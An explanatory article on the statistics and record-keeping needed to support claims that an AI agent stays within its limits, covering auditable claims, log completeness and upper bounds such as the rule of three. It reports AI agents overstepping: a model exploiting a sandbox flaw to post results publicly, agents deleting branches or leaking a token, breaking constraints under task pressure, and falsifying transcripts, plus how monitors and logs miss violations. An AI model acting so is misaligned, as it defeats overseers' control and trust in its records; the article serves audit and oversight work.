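# How many logged actions justify the claim that an AI agent stays within its limits

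## What a log of agent actions can and cannot show

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send email or call other programs, often in long sequences with little human review of each step. Organisations that run agents set limits on what the agents may do and keep logs of their actions. When nobody finds a breach in a long log, people cite it as evidence that the limits hold. A supplier might tell a customer, for example, that its agent has taken a million actions without leaving its limits. Whether this shows that the limits hold depends on what exactly the supplier is claiming and how the log was produced.

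### A coding agent with a million clean actions

In this invented example, a software company uses a coding agent to fix bugs and add small features. Each task starts one episode, which is the agent's run from the assignment to the finished change. The agent takes 100 actions per episode. An action is one tool call, such as opening a file, running the tests or pushing code to a shared repository, and normally fills one line of the log. Over three months the agent completes 10,000 episodes, so the log holds 1,000,000 actions. Real episodes vary in length, but a fixed 100 keeps the arithmetic simple.

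The company has also stated a boundary on what the agent may do. The agent may change only its task's code branch, may use only the credentials issued for that task, and may not send company data to outside services. A violation is an action the agent executed that falls outside this boundary, so an attempt that a safeguard blocked does not count. The company's reviewers went through the log and found no violation. This makes it a clean log, even if a violation took place that they did not find.

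A log of this size is realistic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents of the company's customers. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the invented log had the same mix, about 8,000 of its million lines would record actions that seemed irreversible, and most of the rest would record routine work.

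An agent can exceed its limits without hostile intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal use: an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to finish the job and took more initiative than the user intended.

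*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a way to check providers' promises about their agents. Each line of its log records the tool's name, the arguments, the reported result and any decision that gave permission. A check can use only what is in these records. If the coding agent runs a script and the log holds only the script's name, a reviewer cannot tell from that line what the script changed.

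### Three ways to enforce a boundary

A written boundary doesn't restrain an agent until someone enforces it. The company can do this with code that blocks actions, a second model that classifies them, an instruction to the agent, or a combination of these.

Code can enforce an agent's limits by checking each proposed action against fixed rules, or by having the operating system withhold access to files and networks. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that the software enforces permission rules, whereas written guidance only shapes what the model tries to do. This enforcement fails when it covers less than its owner believes. The same documentation warns that a rule against a command matches the usual forms of that command and misses others, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A sandbox, which confines commands at the level of the operating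 system, is stronger where it is running. But Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools. If it cannot start, the default setting lets commands run unconfined.

Code can also contain flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up.

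A classifier suits limits that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as "do nothing the user has not authorised". Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows edits inside the project and low-risk actions such as reading files, and uses a classifier model to judge the remaining actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite history. With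 only 52 cases, the true share of missed actions could be much higher or lower than 17%, though it is clearly not zero.

An instruction is the weakest of the three because nothing stops the agent from ignoring it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism can enforce the limit. Compliance can also fall during a run. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials on 12 models and compared prohibitions with instructions to do something. In one model, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with the positive instructions stayed at 100%. An operator who monitored only the required actions would have noticed no change.

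Pressure to finish a task also affects how often agents break their limits. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. The models broke it in 29.2% of cases, and in 58.3% when the researchers made them more persistent.

Classifiers and instructions can also fail because the model lacks the fact that makes an action a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look appropriate and have the user's approval, but break company policy because of a fact the agent can't see. For example, the coding agent might send a log file to an approved contractor without knowing that the contract ended the day before.

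### Three claims that people confuse

"The agent stays within its limits" can mean that no violation occurred during the three months (the period claim), that violations are rarer than some stated rate (the rate claim), or that violations cannot happen (the architecture claim). Each claim needs different evidence.

The period claim concerns a finite set of past events, so in principle it needs no statistics, only a complete record and a review that misses nothing. Both are hard to get. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why the agent's own log cannot establish that the record is complete. Suppose the log lists two emails, both authorised. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, unauthorised email that was not logged. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of reading it can tell them apart.

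Digital signatures cannot reveal a missing log entry, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agent records. A chain of cryptographic checks over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For the coding agent, the natural outside record is the repository server's log of every push. Brömme (2026) argues in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that even independent records raise confidence without establishing that nothing happened off the system.

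Review also has limits. When Wu and Gong had people review 600 agent runs, the reviewers changed 32 of the test cases' original labels. Under the framework in *Auditable Agents* (2026), the verdict on a log line is undecidable if a required field is missing, however many other fields are present. Counting such a line as clean would be a mistake.

Careful organisations often claim less than that an agent stayed within its limits throughout a period. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" over several weeks. This covers only what the company noticed, and the word "serious" allows for lesser incidents. A reader who concludes that no circumvention occurred is also assuming that the monitoring was complete.

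The rate claim, such as "the agent commits fewer than one violation per 100,000 actions", describes the process that produced the log. The company has to set the tolerated rate, which is the highest rate the claim allows, before reading the log. The claim can be true even if the log contains violations. For example, an agent that commits one violation per 200,000 actions meets the claim, but would commit five on average in a million actions. The claim can also be false when the log contains no violations, because a short log may have none by luck.

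A claim about how often an agent breaks its limits requires a count of the occasions on which it could have done so, and several assumptions. The simplest calculation assumes that those occasions are independent of one another, that the review found every violation, and that the agent, its tools and its tasks stayed the same. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for agents that work in many steps, identifies the main risk of such certificates as people treating them as unconditional safety claims, when they rest on assumptions that the audits do not test.

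People usually want to claim that an agent's architecture makes violations impossible, but counting logged actions cannot establish this. An agent that commits a violation once in ten million actions will still produce a clean log of a million independent actions about 90% of the time. An agent that can never commit one will always produce a clean log, so a clean log gives little reason to think an agent is one kind rather than the other. A log a hundred times as long would almost certainly expose the one-in-ten-million agent, but an agent with a rate of one in a billion would still have about a 90% chance of a clean log. However long the log is, some violation rate above zero would probably have left it clean. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) makes the corresponding point about research in general, which is that data that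 fit "no effect" also fit many small effects, so they cannot prove that the effect is zero.

A log also covers only the situations that arose, and more data of the same kind does not change that. OpenAI's sandbox already had its weakness when the earlier models were giving up, but their logs would have shown no use of it, however many times they gave up. If none of the coding agent's 10,000 tasks tempted it to borrow a credential, the log provides very little evidence about what would stop it from doing so.

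The architecture claim needs an argument about the mechanism: which paths lead to a forbidden action, what blocks each path, and why the block cannot fail or be bypassed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents a design that bounds an agent's authority by construction, and the core of a working version passed every trial of that property. Yet Tallam describes the guarantees as argued from the structure, not formally proved, and leaves a test of the full system with a live agent for later. Evidence of this kind also has to match the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and environment in force, so a proof about a sandbox does not cover a session in which the sandbox was off.

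A single confirmed violation refutes the period claim for the months in which it occurred and the architecture claim for that configuration, but it does not necessarily refute the rate claim.

### What "95% confidence" means

A log supports a claim about an agent's violation rate by giving an upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the log at a stated confidence level. Finding the bound means calculating, for each possible rate, how often an agent with that rate would produce a log as clean as this one. At one violation per 100,000 actions, a million independent actions would come out clean about once in 22,000 attempts. At one per million, they would come out clean 37% of the time, so that rate can't be ruled out. With 95% confidence, the method discards every rate at which a clean log would occur less than 5% of the time, and the upper bound is the highest rate left. For the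 coding agent, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3 violations per million actions. This assumes that every action is an independent opportunity for a violation, which is doubtful for 100 actions within one task.

The 95% describes the method. If many companies computed such bounds and all their assumptions held, at most about 5% of the bounds would fall below the true rate. This does not mean that this particular agent's true rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a finished interval either contains the true value or does not. Calculating a probability for this agent also requires a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each rate was before anyone read the log.

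A 95% confidence bound can be wrong for every agent with a clean log. Suppose 1,000 agents each commit 4 violations per million actions, and each has a log of a million independent actions. About 18 of them will have a clean log by luck. For a clean log of that length, the 95% upper bound is 3 violations per million, which is too low for all 18. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because it errs in only about 18 of the 1,000 cases, fewer than the 5% allowed.

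This misreading is common even among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, including that the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the test's wording, so the problem may be smaller than the 2% figure suggests, but later studies also found widespread errors. A company that publishes an upper bound should expect readers to take "95% confidence" to mean "95% safe", and should explain the term in the same sentence.

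### The order of the work

A company first words the claim, including the boundary and the tolerated rate, before anyone reads the log, because otherwise it could choose ones that the log happens to satisfy. It then checks that the log can settle the claim, since a gap in the records makes any number computed from them unreliable. If the log passes, the company computes an upper bound on the violation rate under the simplest assumptions, then corrects it for actions that resemble one another, violations that the reviewers missed and repeated looks at a growing log. It keeps monitoring afterwards, since a new model version or a new kind of task can change the rate. For violations too rare or too severe to wait for, it adds evidence from tests that deliberately push the agent towards the boundary and from examination of the mechanism that enforces it.

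## Word the claim and check that the log can settle it

The software company wants to tell customers that its coding agent stays within its limits. Nobody can check that claim until the company specifies which limits it means, which months the claim covers and which records would reveal a breach. The company has to do this before anyone opens the log. It may then find that the log could not settle the claim, whatever it contains.

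### The parts of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes what verdict follows from what the records contain

"Our agent is safe" lacks all four. "The agent pushed code only to its task's branch in March" is better, but it leaves out whether the evidence is the repository server's log or the agent's own, and how to treat a missing day of records.

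This check comes from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the necessary evidence is available. Who writes the log matters more with agents, because an agent often writes the only record of what it did and sometimes records its own approvals too.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in a period met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Some violations consist of something missing, such as approval for an email. To contradict a claim on that ground, the auditor needs a complete record of approvals for the period, because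 the approval could have been given and its record lost.

### A claim about email, checked against five sets of records

Zhao applies the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but its policy P-7 is more exact. Before an email with an attachment leaves the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

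Zhao rewrites the claim to state that throughout March 2026, the agent complied with version 3 of P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm. An auditor can check this against the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway through which all external email must pass. The new claim is narrower than a customer who had read only the original would expect, because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents going to the same recipient.

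An auditor who receives only the agent's configuration cannot tell whether the claim is true. The settings allow the agent to email any address and include an approval step, but they do not record the emails it sent.

With all three logs, the auditor can confirm that an email from 4 March met the policy. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an email with the same recipient and hash. To support the claim about March, the auditor still has to find a matching approval for every other delivery.

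Two days later the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window under a user's name, but neither that log nor the authorization server's complete log contains a grant. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires an approval on the authorization server, and a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface doesn't meet that requirement. This one email therefore contradicts the claim for the whole month.

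For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its storage. The email's status is undecidable, so reporting a violation would be as wrong as reporting compliance. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which of these happened until the gateway also records which program sent each email.

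Zhao constructed these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent, but the logic still holds. Because supporting the claim requires evidence about every email, a firm with incomplete records cannot support it, though one well-documented bad email is enough to contradict it.

### Set the tolerated rate from future use

The firm's claim covers one past month. The software company wants to make a rate claim, that violations are rare enough for customers to rely on the agent in the months ahead. It needs to set a tolerated rate based on how customers will use the agent.

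Let p be the violation rate per action and N the number of actions still to come. On average, the agent will commit pN violations. If the actions are independent, the chance that none of the N actions is a violation is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pN). The chance of at least one violation is about 1 − e^(−pN). To find the tolerated rate, the company sets this equal to q, the highest chance of a violation it can accept, and solves for p = −ln(1 − q) / N.

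Suppose a customer will run another 1,000,000 actions and accepts a 5% chance of one or more violations. Then pN is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051, and p is about 5 in 100 million, or one violation in roughly 20 million actions.

| Acceptable chance of at least one violation in 1,000,000 actions | Expected violations (pN) | Tolerated rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 69 in 100 million |
| 20% | 0.22 | 22 in 100 million |
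| 10% | 0.11 | 11 in 100 million |
| 5% | 0.051 | 5 in 100 million |
| 1% | 0.010 | 1 in 100 million |

When the acceptable chance is small, dividing it by N gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut is safe even when violations come in clusters, because the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations.

If a log of a million actions contains no violations, the upper bound on the agent's violation rate is about 3 per million actions. An agent with exactly that rate would commit three violations on average in its next million actions, with a 95% chance of at least one. The log therefore doesn't assure a customer that the next quarter will be free of violations.

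N has to count the actions of everyone who relies on the claim. If the supplier has 50 customers who each run a million actions, and it wants at most a 5% chance that any of them has a violation, N is 50 million and the tolerated rate falls to about 1 violation per billion actions.

The acceptable chance also depends on the harm. When the coding agent pushes to the wrong branch, an engineer can usually undo the change in minutes, so the company might accept one such violation per 100,000 actions. But nobody can recall company data once it has reached an outside service. A single rate would be too strict for the branch rule or too lax for the data rule, so the company should make a separate claim for each rule.

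The company's claim about data might be that "Over these three months, in configuration 14, the coding agent sent company data to outside services at a rate below 5 per 100 million executed actions." This claim needs a different decision rule from the one for the emails, because a single violation does not automatically refute a rate. The company can call the claim supported if the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is below the tolerated rate, contradicted if the data rule out every rate that low, and undecidable otherwise. When computing the upper bound, it should count as a violation every action whose status nobody could determine.

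The company now knows, before reading the log, that its million actions cannot support this claim, because even a log with no violations would not rule out rates up to 3 per million. But one confirmed leak would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than the tolerated rate, at which a log of this length would contain a violation only about 5% of the time.

### Find what the agent's log leaves out

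A log may fail to settle a claim because of its length, or because the agent or the software that runs it wrote the log. Such a log looks the same whether or not there was an unlogged violation. Zhao uses this to prove that no decision rule that avoids wrong verdicts will ever return "supported" from the audited party's records alone, however many lines they contain.

Most agent software offers nothing better by default. *Hearsay* (2026), which reported the experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, also examined the records of sixteen deployed agent frameworks. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log written by the running software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove it.

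Zhao's proofs assume that the audited side may leave actions out of the log but never records one it did not take. That assumption is generous. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale.

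The remedy is to compare the agent's log with a second record written by a different system, such as a mail gateway. The auditor first looks in the agent's log for each email that the gateway delivered from the agent's account, and notes any that the log omits. The auditor then looks in the gateway's record for each email in the agent's log. If an email has no matching delivery, it failed, went out by another route or never existed.

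The auditor has to match the emails in the agent's log to those in the gateway's record one by one, because equal totals can hide errors. If both show 500 emails, the log may still be missing one real email and contain one invented one. Matching requires both records to include a shared identifier and the details that determine each action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment's hash. A standard log may not include these. Zhao points out that a current draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for agent audit records and that none of them holds the recipient of an email.

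The second record must also be independent in its writing, and a separate place of storage does not make it so. If the coding agent's software sends a copy of its log to another company's server every minute, that company can show that nobody changed the copy later. It knows nothing about actions that the software never reported. For the coding agent, each part of the boundary needs its own outside record:

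| Part of the boundary | Record that the agent does not write | What this record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the task's branch | The repository server's log of pushes | Changes to copies of the code elsewhere |
| Use only the task's credentials | The log of the service that issues and checks credentials | Passwords that the agent found in a file and used on another system |
| Send no company data to outside services | The network gateway's log of outgoing connections | The content of encrypted traffic, and connections that avoid the gateway |

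The right-hand column never becomes empty, because no record covers a route that nobody thought of. Brömme suggests a partial measure for this, the share of expected events that appear in the records. The list of expected events has to come from outside those records, such as from a workflow specification. Suppose the company's task tracker shows 10,000 finished tasks, each of which should have ended with a push, but the log contains final pushes for only 9,940. Coverage is 99.4%. Taking the number of expected pushes from the log itself would give 9,940 out of 9,940, because the 60 missing tasks would be left out of both counts.

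A gap of 0.6% may be harmless for a loose claim, but the stricter the claim, the fewer records the company can lose. At 100 actions per task, the 60 missing tasks contain 6,000 actions. If just one of those was a leak, the leak rate across the million actions would be 1 in a million, which is 20 times the tolerated rate of 5 in 100 million.

### Unaltered entries and missing entries

When asked whether a log is complete, meaning that it has an entry for every action, suppliers often describe how well they protect the existing entries. That protection supports the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries after they were written, but a log with perfect integrity can still omit half of the actions.

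*Auditable Agents* ranks log integrity in four levels: no protection, storage that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. A signature lets an outsider verify who signed an entry. If an action was never logged, the chain connects the entries before and after it, and every check passes.

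A hash chain does not fully protect even existing entries. Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that the chain alone cannot reveal that someone cut off its end. If the coding agent's log records a violation 200 lines from the end, deleting everything from that line onward leaves a shorter chain in which every remaining link is valid. Someone who controls the whole log and its signing key can also change an early entry and rebuild everything after it. The usual defence against both is to give the latest hash to another party at regular intervals, which protects every entry up to the last handover because the log must then match a hash its owner can no longer change.

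Zhao advises customers who hear that a supplier's logs are "tamper-proof" to ask which record of the same actions is written by something other than the agent. The answer is better evidence of whether the logs are complete than any description of the cryptography.

### Match the log with the changes it should explain

If no gateway keeps a second log, the state of the files or database can take its place. Metere (2026) proposes a two-way test for this in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*. The software takes snapshots of the files before and after a run and lists every change by operation and target, for example "deleted, report A". It then lists, in the same form, every irreversible action that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The run passes only if the two lists are identical, including how often each item occurs.

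Suppose the log shows approved deletions of reports A and B, but the snapshots show that A and C are gone. The run fails twice, because C was deleted without a log entry and B still exists despite having one. The test detects four kinds of failure: a change that bypassed approval, a log entry for a change that never happened, an approved action whose failure wasn't logged, and an action that hit the wrong target.

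In Metere's simulations, agents with destructive roles worked on collections of 10 to 200 files. The test passed all 5,400 runs without a planted fault and flagged all 21,600 runs with one. These results show that the software carries out the test correctly, but not how much of real agents' misbehaviour it would find, because every planted fault was one of the four kinds that the test detects by definition.

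The test has gaps that matter for the coding agent. It compares operations and targets but not content, so a push of stolen customer data to the correct branch would pass. It also can't detect an agent reading a file and sending it out through a channel the snapshots don't cover. Comparing two snapshots also misses anything the agent did and then reversed. If the agent pushed to a forbidden branch and restored the old version a minute later without logging either step, the snapshots would be identical, but the repository server's log would show both pushes. When an event log written independently of the agent exists, it is better evidence than a comparison of snapshots.

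### Record each action before it runs

All these comparisons look for gaps after the fact, but *Bounded Agents* describes a design that prevents some of them. Every tool call passes through a gateway outside the model, which writes a record to separate, append-only storage before it lets the action run. If the gateway cannot reach that storage, it refuses the action, whereas an ordinary system would let the agent carry on without a record.

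Muruaga concludes that every executed action has a record, but this holds only for actions that pass through the gateway, and it assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway or the storage. An agent that can open its own network connection can still act unrecorded. The agent also cannot act when its log is unavailable, which an operator may find hard to accept if customers depend on the agent. Speed is less of an obstacle, since 99% of the gateway's authorisation checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in Muruaga's tests on an idle machine, not counting network delays.

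A record written before an action shows that the gateway allowed it, but the action may then have failed. Since a violation is an executed action, the log needs a second entry for the result. Metere's design links the request, the decision and the outcome of each irreversible action through a shared identifier. If the outcome is missing, perhaps because the system crashed after the decision, the action's status is undecidable until another record shows what happened. Each record should also identify the configuration in force, so that the company can later tell which actions came before a change.

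### What the EU's Article 12 requires of logs

Some companies will have to keep logs by law. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, they must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

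Among high-risk systems, the article sets minimum log contents only for those used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a high-risk system already in use before its starting date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design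 changes. A coding agent that fixes bugs may never count as high-risk.

Article 12 leaves open most of what an auditor of a specific claim needs to know, including who should write the log, whether there must be a second record to compare it with, and which records would settle the claim. A log that only the agent's own software writes could fit the article's wording and still be unable to support the claim that the agent stayed within its limits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not even satisfy the article where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise in how they delegate, oversee and correct one another. Technical standards may eventually fill in some details. When Zhao checked in September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft,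 and a European one was awaiting approval.

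## Compute how many clean actions the claim needs

Once the company has set a tolerated rate, it must calculate how many clean actions would support the claim. Under ideal conditions, the answer is about 3 divided by the tolerated rate. The number rises if the log contains violations or the company wants a good agent to pass reliably.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent commits violations at a rate of p per action. It completes one action without a violation with probability 1 − p, and n independent actions with probability (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that the agent's rate is below p, the log must be so long that an agent with rate p would rarely keep it clean. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

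(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). The right-hand side is −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. An agent with a rate above p would be even less likely to produce a clean log, so checking p itself is enough.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate from a log. If n actions contain no violation, the bound is about 3/n, which for the coding agent's million actions is 3 in 1,000,000. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The difference matters only for short logs. For 20 clean trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, gives an exact bound of 13.9%, while 3/n gives 15%. The exact formula is easy to get wrong. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems: Comments and Replies* (2002), a set of letters to a statistics journal, Richard Browne wrote 0.95 where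 the formula needs 0.05. With a million actions, that error would make the bound 58 times too low.

The rule became well known through a medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the 1983 paper's main example. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has been used on 167 patients without a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one,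 there would still be about a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. To show at 95% confidence that the new agent is safer, doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

A decade later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

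For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula. Its logarithm is −4.605, so the requirement rises to about 4.6/p.

| Tolerated rate | Clean actions needed at 95% confidence | Clean actions needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 5 in 100,000,000 | about 60 million | about 92 million |

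Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more clean actions, while showing that the violation rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. The coding agent's log is more than long enough for the branch rule, where the company tolerates 1 violation in 100,000 actions. For the data rule, where it tolerates 5 in 100 million, the company would need 60 million clean actions, which would take the agent 15 years at a million every three months.

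Published safety tests of AI models have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful responses. A model that responded harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still get a clean result 59% of the time. If the tolerated rate is 1 in 100, however, a test needs clean responses to only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many, so Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless.

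Anyone who computes the bound with standard software should check whether it is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so its upper end after a clean log is 3.69/n instead of 3.00/n. The one-sided bound is the right one for a claim that violations are rare, because that claim needs only an upper limit, but either is acceptable if the company states which it used.

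### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires that the actions are independent, that each has the same chance of being a violation, that the review found every violation, and that the company chose n before it saw any results. All four conditions are hard to meet with real logs.

The coding agent's 100 actions within a task share the same instructions and often the same misunderstanding, so the log contains fewer independent opportunities than it has lines. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the rule to a detector of AI-written text, where the error to avoid is flagging a human-written document. It warns that including several test documents by one author can invalidate the calculation for the same reason.

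If some actions are riskier than others but all are independent, the bound still holds for the average rate across the log. It may not hold for next quarter's actions, which may include more of the risky kind.

No formula can make up for a careless review. When a treatment reportedly had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

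Fixing n in advance prevents the company from choosing a favourable moment to stop counting. The coding agent's log meets this condition if the company chose the three-month period beforehand, but not if it kept checking the log and stopped when the bound looked good.

The calculation also needs exact counts of violations and actions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published zero and near-zero results, and points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero events. If a supplier rounds to one decimal place, "0.0% of a million actions" could cover up to 499 violations.

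### When the log contains violations

A log with a few violations has to be longer than a clean one to support the same tolerated rate. The reasoning is the same, except that we now compute how often an agent with violation rate p would commit that many violations or fewer.

Let μ be the number of violations that an agent with rate p would commit on average in n actions, so μ = np. When violations are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k violations as e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. If the review found one violation, the company adds the chances of none and one, and looks for the μ at which they total 5%:

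e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

The solution is μ = 4.74, so the upper bound is 4.74/n and the company needs at least 4.74/p actions. Hanley (2003), in *The Poisson Distribution*, a set of course notes by the co-author of the 1983 paper, tabulates these limits for larger counts:

| Violations found | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Actions needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" at 95% |
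|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 4.61/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 6.64/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 8.41/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 10.05/n | 775,000 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound does the same with the binomial distribution, which is exact for a fixed number of independent actions. The two bounds are close even for short logs, and practically identical for logs of many thousands of actions. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, needed 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The Poisson limits would have given 46, 78, 107 and 134.

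These limits let the company determine, before it opens the log, how many violations would support or contradict its branch claim. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 100,000, a million actions would contain 10 violations on average. With four violations, the upper bound is 9.15 per million, so the log supports the claim. With five, it is 10.51 per million, slightly too high. To contradict the claim, the company needs a lower bound above 10 per million, which it finds by calculating how often an agent at the tolerated rate would commit at least as many violations as the log contains. According to Hanley's table, that takes at least 16 violations. With five to 15, the log neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

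The log is too short to support the data claim, but a single leak in it would refute the claim, because the lower bound on the leak rate would then be 5.1 in 100 million, just above the tolerated 5.

A long log can be reassuring even if it contains a violation. If the agent's violation rate is either 10 or 5 per million actions, exactly one violation in a million actions is 74 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur makes the general point that a single failure is evidence for the lower rate when the higher rate predicts several.

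### Why the usual margin of error fails near zero

The margin of error used in opinion polls comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. For rare events, the margin is a multiple of the square root of the observed count. If the log shows no violations, the count and the margin are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, however many actions the log holds. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur in a medical study, and that in such cases researchers often report no interval.

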